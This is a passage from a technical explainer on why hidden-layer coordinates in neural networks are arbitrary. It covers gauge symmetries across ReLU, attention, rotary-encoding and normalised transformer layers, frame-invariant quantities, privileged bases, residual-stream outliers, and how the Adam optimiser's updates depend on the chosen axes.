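# Comparing internal representations across neural networks: arbitrary coordinates, invariant quantities and the choice of a frame

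## Why a hidden layer's coordinates are arbitrary

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The list that a hidden layer (one in the middle) produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. It is a vector h with d entries, called activations, where d is the width of the layer. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final output but sets no target for the hidden vectors, so nobody decides in advance what the third entry of a hidden layer should stand for.

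Researchers compare these vectors across networks to learn whether two models that started from different random weights ended up organised in the same way, what further training changed inside a model, or whether a tool built on one model's activations will work on another's. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace that field from the manual inspection of single neurons to the automatic extraction of features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

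Most of these methods begin with numbers read from h. One can often change the coordinates of h and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's output on any input. A number read from h may therefore describe the network, or only the coordinates used in one copy of it.

### Directions, readouts and where to find them

Much of interpretability rests on the idea that a network encodes a property of its input along a direction in representation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) begins with a well-known regularity from 2013: in the word vectors of a recurrent language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Adding one fixed vector to "king" therefore gives a vector near "queen". Such a vector is called a feature direction. If a researcher adds one to a model's activations while the model runs, to change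 what it writes, it is called a steering vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common way to compute one, which is to record the activations on positive and on negative text and subtract one from the other.

A readout maps the representation h to a number by multiplying each entry of h by a coefficient and adding the results. Each row of the next weight matrix is a readout, and so is a linear probe, which a researcher fits separately to predict a property of the input from h. Lee and colleagues' survey gives the example of a small language model that other researchers had trained on records of Othello games. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

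Most of today's language models are transformers, which have a convenient place to read representations from. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is a running sum that starts as the vector for the current token (a word or piece of a word), and every attention and feed-forward block reads from it and adds to it. The unembedding, a matrix whose rows are also readouts, turns the stream's final representation into one score per token.

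A sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains both readouts and directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The readouts in its encoder find which dictionary entries are active on a given input, and its decoder holds the directions. Anthropic's researchers used an SAE to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it made the model write more about the bridge.

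### The identity

Suppose the next layer computes Wh. Take any invertible d×d matrix D, replace h by Dh, and replace W by WD⁻¹. Then

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = W(D⁻¹D)h = Wh.

A change of coordinates can alter every entry of a hidden layer's representation without changing the network's output. This fact is central to the argument of *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026).

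In the simplest case, changing the weights before h produces the new vector Dh. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a network with two linear layers, W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Replacing W₁ by DW₁, b₁ by Db₁ and W₂ by W₂D⁻¹ gives a network of the same shape that computes the same function with different weights and biases. If the hidden layer has width d, D can be any invertible d × d matrix, so a layer of width 1,000 allows a million independent ways to vary the weights without changing the function. Real networks have nonlinear functions and normalisation steps between their matrices, which restrict which D can be used this way.

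The problem already appears in a layer of width two. Suppose the layer represents one input as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), and the readout is (2, 1), so the outputs are 2 and 1. Let D be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds the second coordinate to the first. Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).

| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| First input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
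| Second input | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Readout | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Output on the first input | 2 | 2 |
| Output on the second input | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine between the two inputs | 0 | 0.71 |

The cosine of two vectors, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is probably the most common measure of how alike two representations are. By this measure, an analyst would call the two inputs unrelated in the old coordinates and fairly similar in the new ones, even though the network computes exactly the same thing in both.

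Applying the old readout (2, 1) to the new second input (1, 1) gives 3 instead of the correct 1. In a frame error like this, the arrays have the right length, the code runs, and the output is plausible but wrong. The old readout still gives the correct 2 on the first input, so checking only that input would not reveal the error.

Cain measured the same effect in small trained networks. In a two-layer network for handwritten digits, transforming the hidden layer and compensating in the classifier left every prediction unchanged and moved the output scores by at most about 0.000015, but it moved the cosines between pairs of hidden vectors by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after, using the Jaccard index (the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear on either list), and got 0.72. Cain interprets this as 28% of neighbours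 changing, which is too high because, with lists of ten, 0.72 corresponds to one or two replacements in each. In a small image classifier, the cosines moved less, by 0.05 on average, and the neighbour overlap was nearly the same. The algebra already guarantees that the predictions stay the same, so the experiment's contribution is to measure the distortion, for a D that Cain chose, at one layer of a small model.

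Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, went further and built the change into the weights of a whole model. They took a 200-million-parameter transformer with a normalisation step that works the same way in any rotated coordinates, drew a random rotation, and multiplied it or its transpose into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The test loss, about 3.02 to begin with, moved by less than the variation between random seeds. (They also found that ordinary training does favour some axes over others. That is a fact about where training ends up, and it doesn't touch the identity.)

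A frame is a choice of coordinate axes and units for a representation space. A gauge transformation changes a layer's coordinates and adjusts the weights to compensate, so that the network's input-output function stays the same. The gauge transformations that a layer or architecture allows form a group, called its symmetry group, because applying two in succession gives a third and each has an inverse. The most common groups are GL(d), which contains all invertible linear maps of d-dimensional space, and O(d), which contains only the rotations and reflections among them.

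An invariant quantity has the same value after every transformation in a stated group. A frame-dependent quantity changes under at least one of them, so its value is meaningful only relative to a specified frame. The same quantity can be invariant under one group and frame-dependent under another. The cosine in the table is invariant under O(2), because rotations and reflections preserve angles, but not under GL(2), which also includes transformations that change angles.

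### Directions and readouts change in opposite ways

A feature direction is at bottom a difference between two representations. If h₁ becomes Dh₁ and h₂ becomes Dh₂, their difference v becomes Dv. A readout w, written as a row, has to go on giving the same number for the same input, so it becomes wD⁻¹. The two rules fit together:

(wD⁻¹)(Dv) = wv.

So the product of a readout and a direction is invariant. It equals the increase in the readout's value when one adds the direction to the activations, and that increase cannot depend on the coordinates.

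Unlike the product, the cosine between the same two objects can change with the coordinates. In the example, the direction (0, 1) and the readout (2, 1) have product 1 and cosine 0.45. After the change of coordinates, they become (1, 1) and (2, −1), and their product is still 1 but their cosine is 0.32.

A change of units is the simplest change of coordinates. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every length by 100 and divides every price per unit length by 100, so the cost of a piece of cloth doesn't change. In a hidden layer, directions transform like lengths and readouts transform like prices per unit length. Mathematicians therefore call directions vectors and readouts covectors.

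Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and steering vectors are both arrays of d numbers in code, and that researchers routinely treat them as the same kind of thing, for instance by taking the cosine between them or by adding a probe's weights to the activations. If someone moves the readout (2, 1) into the new frame by the rule for directions, it becomes (3, 1), which gives 3 and 4 on the two inputs instead of the network's 2 and 1.

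Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no conversion from readouts to directions stays correct in every frame, except the useless one that sends everything to zero. A useful conversion needs an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product works as long as the only changes of frame are rotations and reflections. For those, D⁻¹ is the transpose of D, so readouts and directions transform by the same rule. I suspect this is why confusion between the two so often goes unnoticed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) includes among its questions for mathematicians whether activation space has a natural inner product of its own, one that pairs each probe with the right steering vector.

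If we multiply an SAE's decoder directions by D and its encoder readouts by D⁻¹ on the right, and adjust the biases to match, the same dictionary entries are active at the same strengths on every input. But as Yao and colleagues note, the reconstruction error is also multiplied by D, so its squared length, which the training objective penalizes, generally changes unless D is a rotation or reflection. Training a new SAE in the new frame is therefore a different problem and may well produce a different dictionary.

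The same pattern appears at the output of a language model, which scores each token by the dot product of a context vector (the last representation) and a token vector (that token's row of the unembedding). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that multiplying all the token vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the context vectors by the inverse transpose of A leaves every next-token probability unchanged. Subtracting a constant vector from all the token vectors first also has no effect, because it shifts every token's score in a given context by the same amount and the final normalisation cancels the shift.

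### Where the word "gauge" comes from

The term "gauge" comes from physics. O'Raifeartaigh and Straumann, in *Early History of Gauge Theories and Kaluza-Klein Theories*, trace it to a 1918 paper by Hermann Weyl, who used the German *Eich-* in its everyday sense of calibrating a measure. Weyl hoped to derive electromagnetism from the freedom to choose the unit of length separately at each point of space and time. Einstein immediately objected that two identical atomic clocks would then run at different rates after travelling by different routes, which contradicts the stable spectra of atoms. In the late 1920s Fritz London and then Weyl successfully applied the idea to the phase of the quantum wave function instead of to lengths, and the name was kept.

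Papers on neural networks differ in how literally they use the word "gauge". Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, takes gauge invariance to be a redundancy in a mathematical description and argues that transformers have the same property. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) describes the correspondence with physics as "structural rather than metaphorical". *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) is more cautious and calls the redundancy inside an attention layer only the analogue of a gauge symmetry. There is some reason for this caution, since a gauge transformation in physics may vary from point to point, whereas the identity above uses a single D for every input. The difference doesn't affect the comparison of networks, which uses only the idea of a redundant description.

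### Rewriting one model and comparing two

The identity relates different sets of weights that compute the same function. It is exact and can be proved without experiments. For two separately trained models, we can't determine by algebra whether any D maps the first model's representations onto the second's, even roughly. The models compute different functions, and training may have left them with different information at the layer in question.

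A change of coordinates within one network is easy to confuse with the difference between two separately trained networks. Cain, for example, warns against comparing two networks' coordinates directly because their representation spaces "may differ by an invertible linear transformation", but they may also differ by more than that. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) tests the two cases separately. Sweeney first relabels the coordinates of one model, so that coordinate 17 of the original might become minus coordinate 203 of the copy, and checks that the outputs agree up to rounding error. Other experiments compare separately trained models without assuming that an exact match exists.

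*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) restates a theorem about models of a certain common form. If two such models give exactly the same output probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. But two separately trained models never agree exactly, and how far the conclusion holds when they agree only approximately is a separate question.

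Training returns one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the angles and lengths inside the trained model are facts about that model and that anyone may report them. The equivalent sets of weights that training might have returned still matter, because these angles and lengths are not facts about the function the model computes. A researcher who wants to attribute them to anything wider than that one training run has to show that they recur across seeds and runs, which Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

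## Step one: finding the transformations an architecture allows

The identity (WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh only covers the matrix applied to h. The earlier part of the network must also produce Dh, and if a nonlinear function or normalisation step comes just before h, then for most D no setting of the weights does so on every input. Finding the symmetry group therefore means checking the operations around each layer to see which changes of coordinates the earlier weights can produce and the later weights can undo.

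### Elementwise nonlinearities

A typical hidden layer computes z = Wx + b and then applies a fixed function σ to each entry of z separately, giving h = σ(z). A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Changing W to AW and b to Ab turns z into Az. The next layer can compensate only if there is an invertible matrix B with

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

The layer then produces Bh, and the next weight matrix absorbs B⁻¹. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of matrices A that have such a B the intertwiner group of σ. A and B can differ; for example, if σ squares its input, tripling an entry of z multiplies the same entry of h by nine.

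The earlier width-two example used a change of coordinates A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). For this A, no invertible matrix B satisfies ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z. When z = (1, −1), ReLU(z) is (1, 0), which an invertible B must send to a nonzero vector. But Az is (0, −1), so ReLU(Az) is (0, 0).

Godfrey and colleagues' general argument uses a derivative. Differentiating entry i of the condition with respect to z_j gives

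σ′((Az)_i) · a_ij = b_ij · σ′(z_j).

Suppose row i of A had two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik. If we hold z_j at a value where σ′ isn't zero and vary z_k, the right side stays fixed but the left side changes, because (Az)_i runs through all the real numbers and the slope of σ isn't constant. This is a contradiction, so each row of A has at most one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, each row has exactly one, and these entries fall in different columns. A can therefore only reorder the coordinates and multiply each one by a number. The argument works for any σ that isn't constant or a straight line and that has a derivative at all but finitely many points.

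The remaining step is to find the multipliers a for which some constant b satisfies σ(az) = bσ(z) for every z. For ReLU, any positive a works, with b = a. A negative a fails at z = −1, where the left side is positive and the right side is zero. The ReLU group therefore consists of permutations combined with positive scalings.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU found in many transformers, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The condition now requires Φ(az)/Φ(z) to be constant. A negative a is impossible because Φ(az) would fall as Φ(z) rose. For a positive a, Φ(az) and Φ(z) both go to 1 as z grows, so the constant is 1, which forces a to be 1 and leaves only the permutations. The mismatch under scaling is substantial, even though GELU and ReLU look much alike on a plot. For standard normal inputs and large a, Godfrey and colleagues find that the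 typical difference between GELU(az) and a·GELU(z) grows like 0.127a, which is about 18% of the typical size of GELU(az).

With no nonlinearity at all, every A works with B = A, and the group is GL(d).

Many recent language models have a gated feed-forward layer, which multiplies σ(Gx) entry by entry by a second linear function, Ux. One can multiply a row of U by any nonzero number, even a negative one, and divide the matching column of the next matrix by the same number without changing the output. A gated layer therefore allows scalings even when σ itself does not. A permutation has to move the rows of G and U together.

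The ReLU group maps coordinate axes to coordinate axes, so rewriting a ReLU layer with it changes only the order and scale of the neurons. Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse, that any finite set of rays the whole group maps to itself must lie along the axes. Whether training puts anything meaningful on those axes is a separate question, covered in the next step.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to about 87% accuracy, leaving out skip connections and batch normalisation to stay close to the theory. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix acting on its channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons). Then they froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Over ten repetitions,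 the networks lost significantly less accuracy when the matrix was a permutation with positive scalings than when it was a random rotation.

If the transformation is a group element, an exact repair exists and training only has to find it, but no linear correction in the next layer can undo a random rotation on every input. Later layers can still learn to use the rotated features to some extent, so the loss in accuracy doesn't measure how much information the rotation destroyed. The test covers one small architecture and mainly confirms that the distinction between group elements and random rotations matters in practice.

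The intertwiner group may not contain every change of weights that preserves the function. According to a survey by Zhao and colleagues, permutations and sign flips make up the complete group for tanh networks under known conditions, but ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries. For example, a single ReLU neuron with output ReLU(ax + b) gives zero everywhere both at a = 0, b = 0 and at a = 0, b = −1, yet no rescaling turns one setting into the other. In experiments that the survey cites, networks without hidden symmetries became more common with width and less common with depth. A group derived from the architecture is therefore a lower bound on the symmetries, and two networks that it doesn't connect may still compute the same function. Checking outputs on a finite set of inputs can instead count too many symmetries, since a change of weights may preserve the outputs on those inputs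 and alter them elsewhere.

### Attention heads

An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads multiplies a token's vector x by three matrices to get a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x, each of a small width d_h, often 64 or 128. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix W_O maps the result back to the residual stream.

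No elementwise function acts on the queries, keys or values, so a head has far more freedom than a ReLU layer. Take any invertible d_h × d_h matrix M, replace W_Q by MW_Q, and replace W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K. Then

(Mq)ᵀ((M⁻¹)ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀk = qᵀk.

Queries and keys change in opposite ways, as readouts and directions do, so the scores and softmax weights stay the same. On the value side, averaging commutes with every linear map, so replacing W_V by NW_V and W_O by W_O N⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible N. The order of the heads doesn't matter because the layer adds up their outputs.

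An analysis can easily miss some of the allowed transformations. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, give GL(d_h) for the values but only O(d_h) for queries and keys. This is because they apply the same matrix to queries and keys, and only rotations and reflections then preserve the dot product. Transforming the keys by the inverse transpose of the matrix applied to the queries recovers GL(d_h).

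Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that an attention layer has no further symmetries, under some assumptions. They needed the exact group in order to design networks that take other networks' weights as input. Their theorem assumes that:

- d_h is no larger than the width of the residual stream;
- in every head, the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V have the full rank d_h;
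- no two heads in a layer have the same W_QᵀW_K.

If two sets of weights satisfy these conditions and give the same output on every input of every length, they differ only by an M and an N for each head and a reordering of the heads. The main step in the proof is to show that heads with different score products W_QᵀW_K can't cancel one another. If their contributions add up to zero on every input, each contribution is zero.

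Tran and colleagues note that randomly initialised weights generally satisfy the assumptions. However, training could bring a head close to a lower rank, and its weights could then change in further ways with almost no effect on the output. The theorem is stated for attention without biases or positional encoding. It extends easily to biases, which transform along with their matrices. In models where several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, the heads in each group must also share one M and one N.

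Positional encoding can matter much more. Models that add a position vector to each token's embedding lose nothing, because the position vectors transform with the embeddings. Rotary position encoding, which many language models use, acts inside the head. It splits the entries of each query and key into d_h/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For the token at position i, it turns the point in plane p through an angle iθ_p, with a different θ_p for each plane. If R_i is the matrix that makes all these turns, the score of positions i and j is

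(R_i q)ᵀ(R_j k) = qᵀR_{j−i}k,

because turning back i steps and then forward j steps is the same as turning j − i steps.

Now replace q by Mq and k by M′k. The scores survive for all queries and keys only if MᵀR_tM′ = R_t at every offset t between two tokens. At t = 0 the rotation is the identity, so M′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ, as before. Putting this into the condition for t = 1 gives

MᵀR₁ = R₁Mᵀ.

So M has to commute with the rotations. The planes rotate at different speeds, so a map that commutes with all the rotations can't mix one plane with another. Within a plane, the only invertible maps that commute with rotation are rotations combined with a scaling. Reflections are excluded because they reverse the direction of rotation. Each plane allows one angle and one scale factor. The keys rotate through the same angle as the queries and are scaled by the reciprocal factor.

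For a head of width 128, rotary encoding cuts the query-key freedom from 16,384 continuous parameters to 128. If a model applies it to only some of a head's coordinates, the rest keep their own GL factor. The value-output freedom stays intact because rotary encoding doesn't act on the values. In a common setting, the slowest planes take tens of thousands of tokens to complete a turn, so a map that mixes them hardly changes the scores on a short text and is an approximate symmetry.

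### The residual stream

In a transformer without normalisation, one could multiply the residual stream by any invertible matrix D and compensate in the matrices that write to it and read from it. But almost all transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, which the informal claim that the stream allows "any full-rank" change of basis does not account for.

RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common normalisation layers, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a trained number called a gain. Each gain is tied to a particular axis, so it helps to remove the gains first. This is done by folding, which multiplies the columns of every matrix applied to the normalised vector by the matching gains and then sets the gains to 1. Folding leaves the network's output unchanged. The normalisation then maps x to √d·x/|x|, where d is the number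 of entries in x and |x| is its length.

Suppose x becomes Dx. A reading matrix W then has to become some W′ with

W′Dx/|Dx| = Wx/|x| for every x.

Since W′D and W are both fixed matrices, |Dx|/|x| must be the same for every x, as long as the reading matrices together use the whole stream. Only rotations and reflections, possibly combined with one overall scale factor, stretch every vector equally. The normalisation cancels the scale factor, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Up to that factor, the allowed transformations form the group O(d). The random rotation that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah multiplied into a trained transformer belongs to this group.

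The width-two example shows how a general D can change the outputs. With RMSNorm before the readout (2, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 2.83 and 1.41. In the new coordinates, the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the readout is (2, −1). The first output is still 2.83, but the second falls to 1 because D lengthens the second vector and RMSNorm removes the added length.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies gains and a shift. One can fold the gains and shift into the next weights and biases. Subtracting the mean removes the part of x that lies along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation commutes with this step only if it maps the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. In van Nierop's geometric description, normalised vectors lie on a sphere inside the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector, and the symmetries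 are the rotations of that sphere. With reflections included, the group is a copy of O(d−1). No block receives the mean of the stream as input, so a difference between two models in that coordinate doesn't affect their outputs.

Of LayerNorm, biases and elementwise nonlinearities, only LayerNorm restricts D here. A bias added to the stream can transform with it, and the nonlinearity acts inside the feed-forward layer, after a reading matrix has undone D. François and Ravera, however, count all three among the details that reduce the symmetry of the stream.

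Skip connections impose a different restriction by requiring the same D from the embedding to the unembedding. Each block adds its output to its input, so a stream that enters a block as Dx leaves with Dx still in the sum. If the next block's weights were adapted to a different rotation, nothing in the architecture would convert that part of the sum. Godfrey and colleagues find the same for image networks with skip connections, where layers joined by a sequence of them must share one matrix. The group that Tran and colleagues give for a whole transformer block includes a separate permutation of the d coordinates between the attention and feed-forward parts, but their formula for the block leaves out the skip connections, which would tie that permutation to the rest of the stream.

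The shared rotation may also help training. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that some recent optimisers work well because they exploit residual-stream rotations and query-key symmetries. They report that their own optimiser improved when layers or modules shared a rotation. This is consistent with the residual stream having a single frame, but it is only indirect evidence for their hypothesis.

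Most of the redundancy lies inside the heads. For GPT-2, van Nierop counts about 1.47 million redundant parameters out of 117 million, and by his formula only about 294,000 of them come from rotating the stream. For the largest LLaMA model, he counts 201 million out of 65.2 billion, but his formula ignores the model's rotary encoding. The total falls to about 118 million with the smaller query-key factor derived above and with O(d) instead of O(d−1), since LLaMA uses RMSNorm.

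### Changes that need a different architecture

Some changes of coordinates preserve the network's function only if the architecture changes too. The simplest example is an arbitrary rotation of a ReLU layer's output. The next weight matrix can undo the rotation, but the layer's own weights can't produce it, so the network needs an extra matrix after the ReLU. The intertwiner group contains exactly the changes of coordinates that don't require an extra matrix.

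Van Nierop shows that adding a matrix to each skip connection allows the residual stream to be rotated separately at each stage, because the matrix converts what the skip connection carries into the new frame. The same matrices would also allow a rescaling that varies with depth. They add as many redundant directions as parameters, so the altered model is no more expressive than the original.

One can also remove LayerNorm's restriction. Subtracting the mean is linear, so one can build it into the embeddings and into every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. The mean of the stream is then always zero, and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing the output. The new model allows every transformation in O(d), but it is no longer a LayerNorm transformer.

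Some models share weights by using a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding. A rotation alone preserves this sharing because it changes both copies in the same way. But folding the gains of the last normalisation into the unembedding makes the copies different, so the rotated model generally has to store them separately.

Normalisation also restricts the GL(d) freedom between a language model's token vectors and context vectors. It places the context vectors on a sphere, which the gains then stretch along the axes. A general invertible matrix moves these vectors to a surface that no setting of the gains can reproduce.

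The relevant group depends on the comparison. Training only produces weights that fit the architecture, so two trained copies of one architecture that compute the same function can't differ by a rotation that would need an extra matrix. The larger groups matter when someone rewrites a model before analysing it, or compares models with different architectures. Anyone who claims that a quantity is invariant under a group should therefore also say whether the architecture allows that group.

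The table lists the changes possible without altering the architecture, for networks with normalisation gains folded in and separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The last column gives the number of continuous parameters in each group, which is zero for groups containing only permutations or sign flips.

| Coordinates | Allowed changes | Continuous parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of width d, no nonlinearity | GL(d) | d² |
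| Hidden layer, ReLU or leaky ReLU | Permutations with positive scalings | d |
| Hidden layer, gated | Permutations with nonzero scalings | d |
| Hidden layer, tanh | Permutations with sign flips | 0 |
| Hidden layer, GELU or sigmoid | Permutations | 0 |
| Queries and keys of one head, no rotary encoding | GL(d_h), with the inverse transpose on the keys | d_h² |
| Queries and keys of one head, rotary encoding on all coordinates | One rotation and one scaling in each plane | d_h |
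| Values of one head | GL(d_h), with the inverse in the output matrix | d_h² |
| Order of the heads in a layer | Permutations | 0 |
| Residual stream, no normalisation | GL(d), one matrix for the whole stream | d² |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | O(d), one matrix for the whole stream, apart from an overall scale | d(d−1)/2 |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones vector on its line, one for the whole stream, apart from an overall scale and changes to the unread mean | (d−1)(d−2)/2 |

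## Step two: checking whether training has singled out particular axes

The symmetry group determines which sets of weights compute the same function. Training ends at one of these sets, and it may reach some far more often than others. If so, the coordinates of a trained model carry information, even though the network would have worked just as well in another frame.

Whether training singles out particular axes depends on the loss (including any penalty on the weights), the distribution of the initial weights, and the rule that updates them. If all of these treat every rotation of a layer alike, training is exactly as likely to end in one set of weights as in a rotated copy of it, and no axis can stand out except by chance. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, checks each of these for its own model. The usual penalty on squared weights and plain gradient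 descent both treat rotations alike. Initial weights drawn uniformly from an interval don't quite, and neither does Adam, the update rule used to train most transformers.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or training makes different from arbitrary directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes it as a basis in which features have an incentive to line up with the axes, and notes that they often don't. A privileged basis is therefore a reason to look at single coordinates, but it doesn't guarantee that each coordinate represents a single feature.

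### Axes that a nonlinearity singles out

ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the architecture already distinguishes the axes of a ReLU layer. Godfrey and colleagues tested whether those axes are also easier to interpret than other directions. They used network dissection, a 2017 method that marks the image regions where a channel's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then compares these regions with pixel-by-pixel labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. A channel counts as interpretable if its regions and some labelled concept share more than 4% of the area they jointly cover. This threshold is low, but it is the same in every frame.

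Godfrey and colleagues gradually applied a random rotation and recounted the interpretable units along the way. In ResNet-50, which has a ReLU on the output of each residual block, the fraction of interpretable units fell as the axes turned away from the original ones. In a ResNet-50 without those final ReLUs, the fraction stayed flat. In ConvNeXt, a newer network that also has no nonlinearity there, it rose. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched a concept in any given frame than the ResNet-50 with it.

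The first two results fit the idea that ReLU makes its own axes worth inspecting. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Godfrey and colleagues downloaded the weights of the ordinary ResNet-50 but trained the modified one themselves. The ConvNeXt result is odder, because rotation should make no difference if the axes are arbitrary. The rise in interpretability after rotation suggests that ConvNeXt's axes are harder to interpret than random directions.

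### Outliers in the residual stream

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on a transformer's residual stream, and with RMSNorm the architecture allows any rotation of it. If training placed features along random directions in a stream of width d, each feature would contribute about 1/√d of its length to a typical coordinate, or under 3% when d is 1,280. But Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues then asked why such large values would align with the coordinate axes.

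They reproduced the effect in their 200-million-parameter model. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20–60 of these outlier dimensions out of 1,280.

This count depends on the threshold, so they also used a measure that doesn't need one, the kurtosis of the entries x₁, …, x_d of a single activation vector. If μ is the mean of the entries,

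kurtosis = [average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴] / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]².

The fourth power gives most of the weight to the largest entries. The kurtosis is 3 for entries drawn from a normal distribution and about 1,278 for a vector with a single nonzero entry among 1,280.

If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis should be 3, because the features then point in random directions relative to the axes. Sampling each entry independently from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector gives a random direction, so the entries of such a direction look like a normal sample. An activation vector is a weighted sum of many of these directions, and a weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. The entries of the activation vector should therefore look normal too, however unevenly the features are active.

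In the trained model, the average kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues multiplied the same activations by a random rotation, it dropped to almost exactly 3. Anyone can run this check on a single model by averaging the kurtosis over many tokens, before and after a few random rotations. A value well above 3 shows that some axes are special, but a value of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features that lie on the axes would also give 3 if their strengths were normally distributed.

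They then tested whether LayerNorm was the cause, since it treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. They replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates. The outliers remained, and the distribution's tails were, if anything, slightly heavier.

Rounding was another possible cause. Adding a large number to a small one in 16- or 32-bit arithmetic loses digits of the small one, so a network might benefit from keeping large features on their own coordinates. But the finished model worked equally well after a random rotation of its weights, as described earlier, so it doesn't depend on this. To test whether rounding mattered during training, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and every write.

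Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the first model's activations into the coordinates that its blocks compute in, the outliers reappeared, and the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. The model with independent rotations had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in its early layers.

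So the outliers follow the coordinates of the blocks' weights, and they become large only when many layers share those coordinates. This suggested that the cause was Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's update separately. Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional because they had reached it by elimination, and some other mechanism could still be responsible.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

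Gradient descent subtracts a multiple η of the gradient g from the weights w. If we rotate the weights by Q and leave the function unchanged, the gradient rotates by Q as well, and

Qw − ηQg = Q(w − ηg).

The rotated run therefore stays a rotated copy of the original at every step. An update rule with this property is called equivariant under rotation.

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its squared gradient. It then subtracts ηm/(√v + ε) from the weight, where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η, whatever the gradient's size.

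Suppose two weights have the gradient (12, 5). Adam's first step subtracts (η, η). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (13, 0), Adam subtracts (η, 0), which is (0.92η, 0.38η) in the original coordinates. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinates we use for the weights. Gradient descent would subtract a multiple of (12, 5), in the original coordinates, in both cases.

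Adam squares each gradient entry separately, which doesn't commute with a general rotation. Squaring does commute with reordering the entries, and it removes their signs. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) therefore finds that Adam is equivariant under permutations with sign flips but not under other rotations. Replacing the separate averages v with one average for all weights restores the full symmetry. Muon and Shampoo, two optimisers that process each gradient as a whole matrix, already have this symmetry.

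Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under gradient descent, the two models in each pair remained equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that differed by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their query-key products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56% of their size.

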